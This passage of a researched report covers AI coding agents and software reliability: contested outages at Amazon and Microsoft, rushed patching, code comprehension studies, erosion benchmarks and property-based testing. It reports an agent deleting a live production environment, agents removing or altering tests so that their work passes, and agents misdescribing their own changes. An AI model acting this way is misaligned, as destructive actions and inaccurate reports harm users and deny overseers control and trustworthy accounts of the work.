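Microsoft writes in its report that "this change was not caused by AI tooling". The company had also denied that AI was responsible when it first apologised, according to Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage*. The report's wording is odd, since it refers to the cause of a change rather than of the outage, but it most naturally means that no AI tool produced the update. Readers outside Microsoft can't check this, but there is no evidence against it. If it's true, the outage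 is a reminder that well before coding agents existed, large companies shipped defects that appear only in production, and that they still do so without agents. A coding agent working against the same load tests would have got the same passing result.

### Amazon's incidents

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about how much AI had to do with an interruption to Amazon's cloud services in December 2025. In February 2026, the newspaper reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused the 13-hour interruption. According to the report, engineers had let the agent make changes to a live system, and it deleted the environment and created it again. Amazon replied that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China. The company blamed user error, saying that the engineer involved had broader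 permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand.

These accounts are largely compatible. The agent started the interruption by choosing to delete the environment, and the safeguard missing was a limit on its permissions. In both accounts, the agent took an action on a live system rather than writing faulty code that passed its tests, so no test suite would have prevented the interruption. Narrower permissions would have, and a second person's approval might have. Amazon says it has since made that approval mandatory for access to production.

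The dispute widened in March, when the Financial Times and CNBC reported on internal notes for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. Shortly before, the shopping site had been unavailable to many customers for several hours. The notes described a series of incidents in recent months and listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the contributing factors. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve such changes.

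Amazon responded that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. It said an engineer in that one incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also disputed the report about the sign-off rule, so the rule isn't a reliable example of how companies respond to AI-related failures.

The notes are valuable evidence because people inside the company wrote them for colleagues, not for the public. But "AI-assisted" could cover a whole function that an agent wrote, a single line accepted from autocomplete, or the advice from the wiki. Meeting notes can also list a suspected factor before the investigation is finished. Amazon is in a better position to know what happened, though it also sells Kiro and has an obvious interest in the answer. If Amazon's count of one incident is right, there was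 hardly a pattern, and the notes overstated the role of AI. If the notes are right, Amazon must be using a narrower definition. An outsider would need the records of the individual changes to decide between them.

### The other outages of November 2026

The Microsoft failure was the first of several in the US within a week. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the others: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide, Chase customers had trouble reaching their money, the National Security Agency's (NSA) classified network went down, and Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay had an outage. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had problems that week.

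One explanation is that AI models have become very good at finding security flaws, and organisations are rushing to patch them before attackers use similar models to find them. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc cites. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, cites a CNBC report that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

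Several people have linked this rush to particular outages. Three anonymous sources told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately told Congress the same, and that the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages. On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed the banks' problems on "real-time AI cybersecurity patching", according to the summary in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026).

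Reuters reported that the causes of recent tech outages remain unclear, but that experts and US officials consider hurried patching a likely major factor (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that there was no indication so far that the outages were related. Hurried patching could still be a factor, because several organisations could each break something while responding to the same pressure to patch quickly.

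Most of the affected organisations, however, blamed failed system upgrades, according to the Wall Street Journal. *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check by a little-known site called Crosscheck, concludes that the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan (which owns Chase) and the NSA contradict the Washington Sun's sources. It gives a rating of "misleading" to the claim that bank chief executives and the NSA told Congress that AI-driven patches had caused the outages, and "unproven" to the underlying idea that a rush of AI-accelerated patching caused them. Part of this disagreement could be about wording, since a company might describe the same event as a failed upgrade or a failed security patch, but some upgrades have nothing to do with security.

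Moynihan's statement is the strongest of these for the banks, because he runs one of them and spoke publicly under his own name. Crosscheck couldn't take the statement into account, because it had published its verdict six days earlier. Still, a chief executive would rather attribute an outage to urgent security work than to poor engineering. The Washington Sun's sources and Warner's team may also be less independent than they look, since both could be repeating what the same banks and agencies told Congress. The security-patch explanation is weak for the FAA and Apple. It doesn't fit the Microsoft outage well either, because the update involved had been running since July and so can't have been part of a rush in November.

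None of this evidence shows that AI wrote any of the patches. In the Washington Sun's account and in Warner's, AI found the flaws and organisations hurried to fix them. Moynihan's phrase "AI patching" could mean patches for flaws that AI found or patches that AI wrote. Bank of America's 4,000 people suggest that humans were doing much of the work there, though they may well have used coding agents. Amit Shah, the founder of the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches", which implies that AI sometimes suggests the fix as well. But he was describing a general problem and didn't identify a patch behind any of these outages.

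The rush to patch explains why staged release may have helped less than usual. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. A slow release leaves most machines open to attack in the meantime, and attackers can study the patch to learn about the flaw. Rolling back a faulty patch makes the machines vulnerable again. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse.

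But perhaps few flaws need that kind of speed. Of the roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities made public in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%, according to Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck. The true number is probably higher because some attacks go unnoticed. Nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose, but an organisation that can identify the most dangerous ones could patch those within hours and send the rest through an ordinary staged release.

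### Records that could attribute an outage to AI-written code

AI had a different reported role in each of these cases:

| Case | Reported role of AI | Evidence that AI-written code was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Cost Explorer, December 2025 | An agent deleted a live environment | None, the agent took an action |
| Amazon's retail incidents, to March 2026 | Internal notes list AI-assisted changes as a factor, while Amazon says one incident involved AI advice | Disputed |
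| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | None, according to Microsoft | None |
| NSA and US banks, November 2026 | AI found flaws that organisations rushed to patch | None, the authors of the patches are unknown |

These cases can't establish whether AI-written code causes outages or is safe, because most companies never publish how they produced a faulty change, and many may not know. Records of who wrote a change are often unreliable. Claude Code's `/ship` command, for example, opens pull requests in the user's name, so the project's history can show a human author for code that no human typed. People and agents also edit each other's code. To know later how a change was produced, a company has to record at the time which lines came from an agent, with which model and goal, and keep the session log. The log would also show whether the agent had changed a test or left out a check.

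To establish the cause of a failure, the company needs to know not only who or what wrote the code, but also which version ran on each machine when the failure began and which feature flags were on. It then has to reproduce the failure under the same conditions with the suspected change, and show that the failure disappears without the change. Microsoft's return to the earlier Windows code is good evidence that the July update was to blame, but it isn't conclusive by itself, because the engineers were also restarting servers and controlling how quickly traffic came back. A laboratory test on machines with many cores, with and without the update, would separate these effects.

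Test and review records would help explain why nobody stopped the change. If the tests never included the condition that caused the failure, a human author's code with the same defect would probably have passed too, but if an agent had removed the test that covered that condition, the failure is much more attributable to the self-testing loop. The reviewer's comments may show whether anyone compared the change with the specification, which matters more than whether someone approved it.

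Even complete records of one outage can't show that AI makes outages more likely. That requires a count of all changes, including those that caused no trouble. Suppose a company releases 1,000 changes in a month, 800 written by agents and 200 by people. If eight of the agents' changes and two of the people's cause outages, a journalist could accurately report that AI-written code was behind 80% of the outages, even though the outage rate was 1% for both groups. A fair comparison would also account for the kind of work, since a change to the payment system can do more damage than a change to a help page.

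Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared repair rates for agents' and people's changes in this way, but few repairs follow an outage. A company with good deployment logs could make the same comparison for its own outages, though it would need a lot of changes because outages are rare. With 10,000 changes from each group and outage rates of 0.1% and 0.15%, it would expect 10 outages from one group and 15 from the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

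## Code that nobody responsible for it can explain

Faults take longer to find and repair when nobody on the team can explain the code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. An explanation covers what each line does, why the author wrote the code this way, what must stay true for it to work, and what would break if someone changed it.

Take the shop's voucher code after the repair, in which the database checks and updates the voucher in a single step:

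```
UPDATE vouchers SET used = 1 WHERE code = 'X' AND used = 0
```

The program takes off the 20 euros only if this command changed a record. Anyone who knows the language can see that the command marks an unused voucher as used. To explain it, a developer would also need to know that two orders can arrive at the same moment, that one voucher must not pay for both, and that splitting the step into a lookup and an update would bring back the race condition. A developer who doesn't know this might split it, perhaps to show customers a clearer error message, and the shop's tests would still pass.

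### Naur's theory of programming

The classic account of this knowledge is Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

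A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain which part of the real world each part of the program deals with, and why each part is the way it is. They can also respond sensibly when someone wants the program to do something new. To do this, they must see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and Naur thought no set of rules could capture that kind of resemblance.

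His main example is a compiler that one group had built and another wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice from the first, but in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. The original group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but so many additions had piled up that it was no longer useful.

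Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory has dissolved. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and the problem becomes visible only when someone needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. By this definition, code that an agent writes and no one studies is already dead when it ships. Naur drew on his own experience and that of people he knew, so his evidence illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common or costly it is.

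### Diagnosis, repair and later changes

Naur's other example is a company that sold a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. Its fault-finding programmers had worked on the system full time for years, since the design stage. To diagnose faults, they relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and they couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran individual installations had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

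In a live system, a fault can harm more people the longer it takes to find. If it overcharges 50 customers an hour, 25 are affected when a developer finds it in half an hour, but 200 are affected when the developer needs four hours because they first have to work out how the program fits together.

Understanding also affects the quality of the repair. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour, though some fit the program's structure and others are patches stuck onto it. The tests can't tell these apart. Suppose an agent repairs the shop's discount like this:

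```
def amount_due(total):
    if total == 100:
        return 90
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.90
    return total
```

This function charges the right price for every order. A year later the shop raises the discount to 20%, and a developer changes 0.90 to 0.80. Customers whose orders come to exactly 100 euros now pay 90 instead of 80. The original repair worked, but it left a second copy of the discount rule that the next developer had to know about.

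Nobody has measured well how much of this cost comes from lost understanding of agent-written code, but several repository studies offer hints. Rahman and Shihab, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that developers modify agent-written code less often than human-written code, but that the modifications are more often corrections than adaptations to new needs. Developers may be reluctant to touch code they don't understand, or agents may get tasks in parts of the program that rarely need to change. Liu and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems flagged by automatic code checkers were still in the latest version of the project.

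Older research on ownership is also mixed. In 2011, Bird and colleagues found that the number of minor contributors to a Windows component correlated with its failures more strongly than its size or complexity did. That fits Naur's account. An agent that starts each session without memory of the last is in some ways always a minor contributor. But a 2015 study of open-source projects by Foucault and colleagues found that measures of ownership added little to other predictors of quality.

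### Ronacher's argument about local defences

In *The Coming Loop*, from June 2026, Ronacher argues that self-testing loops make code harder to explain. He writes that when a model encounters a failure, it tends to add a defence at that spot instead of changing the design so that the failure can't happen. In a loop, each round can add another defence, so "the system slowly becomes less understandable while appearing more robust".

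The shop's old records, with order totals stored as text, show how this could go. When a sales report crashes on one of them, an agent working from the error log might add this:

```
try:
    total = float(total)
except ValueError:
    total = 0
```

The crash disappears. But Python can't convert `'120,50'`, with a decimal comma, into a number, so the report now counts that order as zero and understates revenue. In a later round, an agent might make the report skip all orders of zero euros, including those that a voucher really had reduced to zero. Ronacher would instead have the team convert the old records once and make the database refuse text in that column. That would establish an invariant, a condition that always holds, so every later function could rely on a total being a number.

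Ronacher says that code from hands-off agents has become worse since autumn 2025, because they now often work for thirty minutes or more without anyone stepping in. He admits that this is partly a matter of taste, and his concern is with code that has to last. He has successfully used loops to port a library to another language, and also likes them for performance experiments, security scans and code that nobody intends to keep.

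Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of his argument in *SlopCodeBench*. They gave 15 coding agents 36 programming problems, each of which grows over three to eight stages. At every stage, the agent gets a new specification and has to extend its earlier code in a fresh session, without the previous conversation. For example, a code search tool starts with Python files and later has to handle other languages and more complicated patterns.

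The researchers measured how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. They used cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function. The original `amount_due` has a CC of 2, and every additional `if` or `except` adds one. Each function *f* then gets a "mass":

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

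Suppose a program has a 16-line function with a CC of 4, a 25-line function with a CC of 5, and a 100-line function with a CC of 12. Their masses are 16, 25 and 120, so the erosion is 120/161, or about 75%. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' programs were 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as 473 open-source Python projects, whose code also deteriorated less often and more slowly. Telling the agents to write clean code lowered initial verbosity by up to about a third, but the code then deteriorated at the same rate, and each stage cost about 12% more. Despite the extra branches, the pass rate on error-handling tests fell from 80.1% at the start to 62.2% at the end, although the later stages also gave the agents more to get wrong.

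These results support Ronacher's claim that code becomes harder to understand. They are weaker evidence that local defences are the cause, since useful features add branches too. The comparison with people is rough, because a new program that gains a major feature at every stage will probably deteriorate faster than an established project.

Ronacher's claim that models aren't improving holds for some of them. His complaint is mainly about Claude Code, and average erosion rose slightly between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, from 0.70 to 0.76. Between GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.5, it fell from 0.73 to 0.49, and verbosity fell from 0.50 to 0.32. Companies now use newer models than these, so the trend could have changed.

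Agents may add many defences, but few tests check them. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 agent-written pull requests and found that error handling was consistently the least tested kind of code. The tests missed up to 86% of it in Java and 81% in Python. A fallback like the one in the sales report could therefore stay in a program for years without a test running it.

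*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), however, found more intricate control flow and more improper exception handling in the human code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that an early case study of one project found that agents' pull requests changed the code's complexity less often than people's did. These results suggest that needless complexity isn't a fixed property of AI-written code, but they don't directly contradict Ronacher, whose argument is about what builds up when agents keep extending their own work with little supervision.

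### What developers understand of code written with AI

Several experiments in 2026 measured understanding directly. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Half could ask an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

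The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the work. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

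How developers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Four who repeatedly had it debug or check their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions scored 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two who generated the code and then asked questions about it scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more motivated ones may have asked better questions and learned more.

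*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understood their own programs, rather than a library as in that experiment. In the study, 54 computer science students built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both groups then answered unannounced questions about their own code.

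| Question | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the students who used the agent barely recognised their own code. They did as well as the others on questions about the effects of a change, but those questions offered four possible answers and showed the relevant snippet, so the students didn't have to do the harder work of finding it in a large program.

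The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it started with better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the groups did about equally well. A good first version can make up for some lost understanding when a team has to modify agent-written code without an agent.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) used a task closer to ordinary maintenance. Its 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat model (Qwen3-32B), and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the two methods the participant had produced and five in a prepared version of the third, and asked the participant to find them.

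| Code | Errors found | Average time spent | Share of markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Using the model saved about ten minutes of programming per task and added half a minute to the search for errors. The added time may have been small because the methods were short and the participants had worked on them the same day. Some expected the difference to grow with the size of the task. One who had submitted the model's code as soon as the tests passed called it "a problem for my future self".

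People can also quickly forget code they wrote with AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students used AI for a programming task and 26 did not. The AI users got better marks on the task (0.89 against 0.69 out of 1) but remembered less of what they had submitted (0.41 against 0.53). Two days later, 41% of them couldn't recall a single line of their code, compared with 4% of the others.

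Not every experiment found a loss. Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-person experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension between people who worked with and without AI. In another, by Qiao and colleagues, 15 people working on existing code got more done with GitHub Copilot but understood the code no better, though those who checked their work more often understood much more. All these studies are small, and most used students, short tasks or models that were already outdated. They also had people working alongside the AI. In a self-testing loop that runs unattended, the developer may never look at the code, so the loss is probably greater.

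### Whether the model can explain the code instead

If the team can't explain the code, it can ask a model to. The model can work out what the code does by reading it, or it can draw on a record made when the code was written, which may show what the code was meant to do. From reading the shop's faulty discount function alone, a model could accurately report that orders above 100 euros get 10% off. That wouldn't help the team find the fault, because the shop's rule isn't in the code. The original ticket or the shop's written terms would show what the rule is.

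A fresh reading of the code works best when the reason it was written that way is general knowledge. A good model could probably identify why the voucher code checks and updates in one step, since race conditions are a standard problem. It can't recover a purely local reason, such as a promise to one customer or a limit in a supplier's system, but it can produce a plausible guess that a reader can't easily tell from a recorded reason. Ronacher warns that models produce convincing arguments for unnecessary defensive code when asked about it.

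Most of the evidence on how accurately agents explain their code covers simple claims, such as what they changed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research by Gong and colleagues showing that agents occasionally misdescribe their own changes in pull requests, as they do in their session reports. A reviewer can check such statements against the edited lines or the test log. Claims about why the code was written a certain way are harder to check, and there's no good estimate of how often they are right.

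Even an accurate explanation doesn't necessarily help people understand the code. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the agent summarised its work and showed every edit, but its users still understood their code less well. The six who asked it to explain the code averaged 64% on the questions, slightly less than users who took other approaches, though they may have asked because they were already confused. The two developers who scored 86% in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had also asked for explanations, so how much an explanation helps may depend largely on what people do with it.

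It now seems too strong to say, as Naur did, that restoring a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", or that a new team should discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh. In his own compiler example, the documentation described the facilities that the second group overlooked, and a model can search thousands of pages for such things in minutes. Naur also expected revival to be slow and frustrating for the people doing it, which matters less when a model does most of the reading. But he also pointed out that a theory rebuilt from the text may differ from the original. Models don't remove this problem, and nobody would notice the difference until a change went wrong.

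A team can avoid some of this by recording, from the start, the ticket, the goal, the options that the agent or developer rejected, and any invariant that later changes must respect. For example, the voucher command must stay a single step because two orders can arrive at once. A short comment with that reason beside the command would help the next developer more than a long summary of the file.

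### Compilers, libraries and inherited code

The main objection is that developers already depend on code they don't understand. Few could explain how their compiler works, and most programs rely on libraries that nobody on the team has read. Ronacher concedes that many large systems were too big for any one person to understand long before language models, and that people have written worse code than agents do.

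| | Specification | Use before the team relies on it | Who can explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established compiler | Language standard or manual | Very wide | Its maintainers |
| Popular library | Documented interface | Wide | Its maintainers, sometimes only one or two people |
| Inherited company code | Often incomplete | Years, in one company | Former colleagues, if anyone |
| New agent-written code | A ticket or prompt | None | The developer who accepted it, if they studied it |

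A developer can ignore the inside of a compiler because its manual describes what it should do, thousands of other users will probably run into a fault first, and somebody else understands it well enough to repair it. Naur's compiler had users who knew nothing of its design, and this caused no trouble while the original group was there. Somebody responsible for a program therefore needs its theory, even though not every user does.

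A compiler also normally turns the same source code into the same program, so developers can keep only the source and regenerate the program when they need it. An agent may write quite different code each time it gets the same prompt, so the team can't treat the prompt as the source and has to maintain the code itself.

Inherited code is a better comparison, and the objection is right that companies run old programs nobody can explain, often for decades. But unlike new agent-written code, those programs have handled years of real orders, and most of the faults that customers noticed are gone. Developers are also most afraid to change inherited code, so it isn't an encouraging model for a company that wants to produce new code faster.

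The objection is strongest for programs with a well-known purpose. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) compared utility programs that agents wrote under a programmer's direction with release-quality versions that people had written without AI. The agents' versions failed less often, so code that no person wrote can be more reliable than release-quality human code. A team could also follow Naur's advice and replace such a program's code instead of reviving it, which takes much less work now than in 1985. That works only if the team knows what the replacement has to do, and it is harder for a program that holds years of customer data.

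Assigning responsibility doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite Treude's finding that the terms of service for coding agents consistently make the user legally responsible for the code, and Seo and colleagues' finding that developers feel less ownership of code as agents become more autonomous. A developer can be liable for a payment system without being able to explain why it charges some customers twice.

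Ronacher adds that if a team can diagnose its code only with a powerful model, it depends on continued access to one, which a price rise or a trade restriction could take away. Compilers hardly pose this risk. Good open-weight models make a complete loss of access unlikely, but a team could still lose its best tool during an outage.

### How much review can make up for

The usual remedy is to have a person review the code before it merges. The 66.9% in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues is a rough, probably optimistic guide to what a reviewer finds in unfamiliar code. The participants read only one short method, had a description of what it should do, and knew it contained errors. An ordinary reviewer sees a change that has passed its tests and may well be correct. The planted errors were also slips such as a swapped operator, whereas a model's mistake can be a plausible misreading of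 the task.

Even at that rate, reviewers will often miss errors in larger changes. If a reviewer has a 67% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, the chance of finding both errors in a change with two is about 45%, and the chance of finding all five in a change with five is about 13%. At the experiment's pace, a reviewer also needs about an hour to read a change with 15 unfamiliar methods, so a developer whose agents open ten such changes a day can't read them all and do anything else. According to InfoQ, the survey for Undo found that debugging and understanding code have replaced generating it as the main bottleneck.

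In practice, a busy reviewer will skim. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students who used an agent and accepted its edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions about their code, while those who accepted edits automatically by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. The file-by-file group also knew more about programming to begin with. Even so, they understood their code less well than the average student who had worked with the chatbot, so reading code closely may not fully replace writing it.

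There is little direct evidence on how detection falls as agents' changes get larger. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a finding that larger agent pull requests merge less often, which could mean that reviewers are more careful with them or that the tasks are harder. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within the same repository, an agent's change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair after the merge. Many commits can mean a large change or many attempts to get the tests to pass. Either way, reviewers can easily use the number of commits to decide which changes to examine more closely.

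Adding a senior reviewer, as Amazon reportedly planned to do for AI-assisted changes, helps only if that person has time and knows the system. Smaller code changes help every reviewer. Seven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed said they already ask models for less code at a time so that they can follow it.

Model reviewers don't get tired and can read every change. Suppose a model finds 75% of the errors in a change, about the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 exposed faulty programs in VIBEPASS, and a person finds 67%. If their misses are unrelated, together they find about 92%. If the person finds nothing that the model missed, the total stays at 75%. The true figure is probably in between, since a model and a person who don't know the shop's rule will both overlook the fault in `total > 100`. The model also has to read the whole change, and the agents Smyth and colleagues tested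 often didn't.

A model's review can find a defect, but it doesn't make anyone on the team better able to explain the code. A human review can do both if the reviewer has to answer questions about the change instead of just approving it. Ronacher's standard is that he should be able to explain what a system does without first asking a model. A team could apply this standard to its riskier changes by having the responsible developer predict what would break if a particular part were changed, then changing that part in a copy of the program. For the voucher code, the developer might predict that splitting the command in two would let a customer use a voucher twice. If the team splits it and every test still passes, the developer has understood something the tests don't check, and the team knows which test to write next.

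## Checks built on a specification: properties, reference programs and proofs

Most of the tests described so far pair one chosen input with one expected result, so somebody has to choose inputs that expose bugs and get every expected result right. A team can instead check the code against a general standard. Property-based testing checks a rule on many generated inputs, differential testing compares the program's outputs with those of a program the team already trusts, and formal verification proves that the code meets a written specification for every input.

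### Property-based testing

A property is a rule that must hold for every valid input. In the notation of Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, a program *f* satisfies a property *P* if:

for every input *x*: pre(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here pre(*x*) means *x* is a valid input. The test needs a generator, which draws valid inputs, and an oracle, which checks the rule on each input and its output. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, draws 100 inputs by default. When one breaks the rule, Hypothesis searches for a smaller input that also breaks it, which makes the fault easier to find.

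Suppose an agent writes a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. An obvious property is that the output is in order, but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The test therefore needs a second property, that the output has the same elements as the input:

```
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = sort(xs)
    assert in_order(ys)
    assert same_elements(xs, ys)
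```

For the input [3, 1, 3], four versions of the function give these results:

| Version of the function | Output | In order? | Same elements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | [] | yes | no |
| Drops repeated numbers | [1, 3] | yes | no |
| Returns the input unchanged | [3, 1, 3] | no | yes |
| Sorts correctly | [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes |

The version that drops repeated numbers is a realistic mistake. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one element and separates the others into smaller and larger ones, and a careless version drops any that equal the chosen one. A check of the second property catches this only if it counts repeats, because [1, 3] and [3, 1, 3] contain the same distinct numbers. For lists of whole numbers, the two properties together allow exactly one output per input, so nobody has to write the expected answers by hand.

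Few business rules can be checked this neatly. For the shop's discount, "a customer never pays more than the order total" is true but too weak, because code with the faulty condition `total > 100` also satisfies it. "A larger order never costs less" is plausible but false, because an order of 99.99 euros costs 99.99 and an order of 100 costs 90, so a test of that property would fail on the correct program. A test that exposes the fault has to check the discount rule itself, so somebody still has to know the rule.

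The generator also has to produce an input that triggers the fault. If the fault occurs only at exactly 100 euros, evenly spread random amounts will almost never trigger it. But if 50 of 100 draws fall within five cents of 100 euros, the chance that at least one is exactly 100 euros is 99%.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents write both parts. It contains 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries, chosen so that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger them and the libraries' own tests would still pass. The agents had to work out the properties from the documentation. When told to use Hypothesis, they found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, but when given a general instruction to write a failing test, it stopped after exposing one bug. A loop with the goal "find a bug" could end just as early.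 The models also missed different bugs, and the eight original models, each run with two prompts, together reliably found 99.5%.

All the planted bugs broke a documented rule and needed no network, clock or outside files. Real projects have many faults that don't meet those conditions, such as a badly displayed page or messages arriving in the wrong order. The benchmark therefore can't show what share of ordinary faults property tests would catch.

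Property-based tests find faults in mature software. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent look for bugs in 100 popular Python packages. Naziri and colleagues later tried the same tool on ten larger programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler, and filed 180 bug reports, 44 of them for bugs that others had already reported. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected 3, and 68 await an answer. For 78% of the tests, the documentation stated the property being checked.

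These checks take modest effort to run. For programs that a test can't call directly, Naziri and colleagues needed about half an hour per type of program, with a model's help, to write the code that starts the program and feeds it inputs. Sorting out false alarms takes more effort. Maaz and colleagues judged only 56% of their agent's reports valid, and would have sent only 32% to the maintainers, even though the agent had already revised tests whose failures it considered false alarms. Such revision is risky, as in LLMLOOP's fourth loop, because the agent may remove the test that found a real bug.

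A property test also can't check behaviour that the program doesn't reveal. One test had to exceed a limit in cronie, a Linux job scheduler, to show how the program had read a line of its settings. Crashes may also need different inputs. On two compilers, specialised tools that generate unusual programs found 23 and 4 crashes, while the property-testing agent found 4 others.

### Differential testing and automatic ports

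In Naziri and colleagues' tests, 41% of the oracles compared the output with another run or another program instead of checking a stated condition. Comparing two programs is called differential testing. A team runs the program being tested and a trusted program on the same inputs, then investigates every difference. The trusted program supplies each expected result, so no one has to write down the rules.

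Ports are the natural use for this method. A port moves a program to another language, and the old version defines what the new one should do. This is partly why Ronacher accepts loops for porting: in *The Coming Loop* he describes it as a mechanical translation that a team can clearly verify. Developers of three ports have published first-hand accounts, and they compared quite different things:

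| Port | What the developers compared | Reported time and cost | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibJS, C++ to Rust | Internal output of both versions, byte for byte | About two weeks | No regressions in about 65,000 tests |
| MiniJinja, Rust to Go | New output with recorded old output | 10 hours, $60 | Unwanted changes, corrected during the port |
| Bun, Zig to Rust | Results on a shared test suite | 11 days, about $165,000 | 19 regressions by July 2026 |

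The strictest comparison was for LibJS, the part of the Ladybird web browser that runs JavaScript. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes porting about 25,000 lines to Rust with Claude Code and Codex, using hundreds of small prompts. Kling required the two versions to produce identical syntax trees (the parsed structure of a program) and identical bytecode (the instructions that the engine runs). Besides using the test suites, he browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep and compared their output for all the JavaScript the browser encountered, which included code that nobody had chosen for a test. By the end of February, Ladybird (2026) had enabled the Rust version by default on all platforms.

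Kling's Rust code copies some details of the C++ version, such as how it assigns temporary storage, only because the bytecode would otherwise differ. He plans to simplify the Rust code once the project can retire the C++ version, but he will then lose the exact match that made checking so easy.

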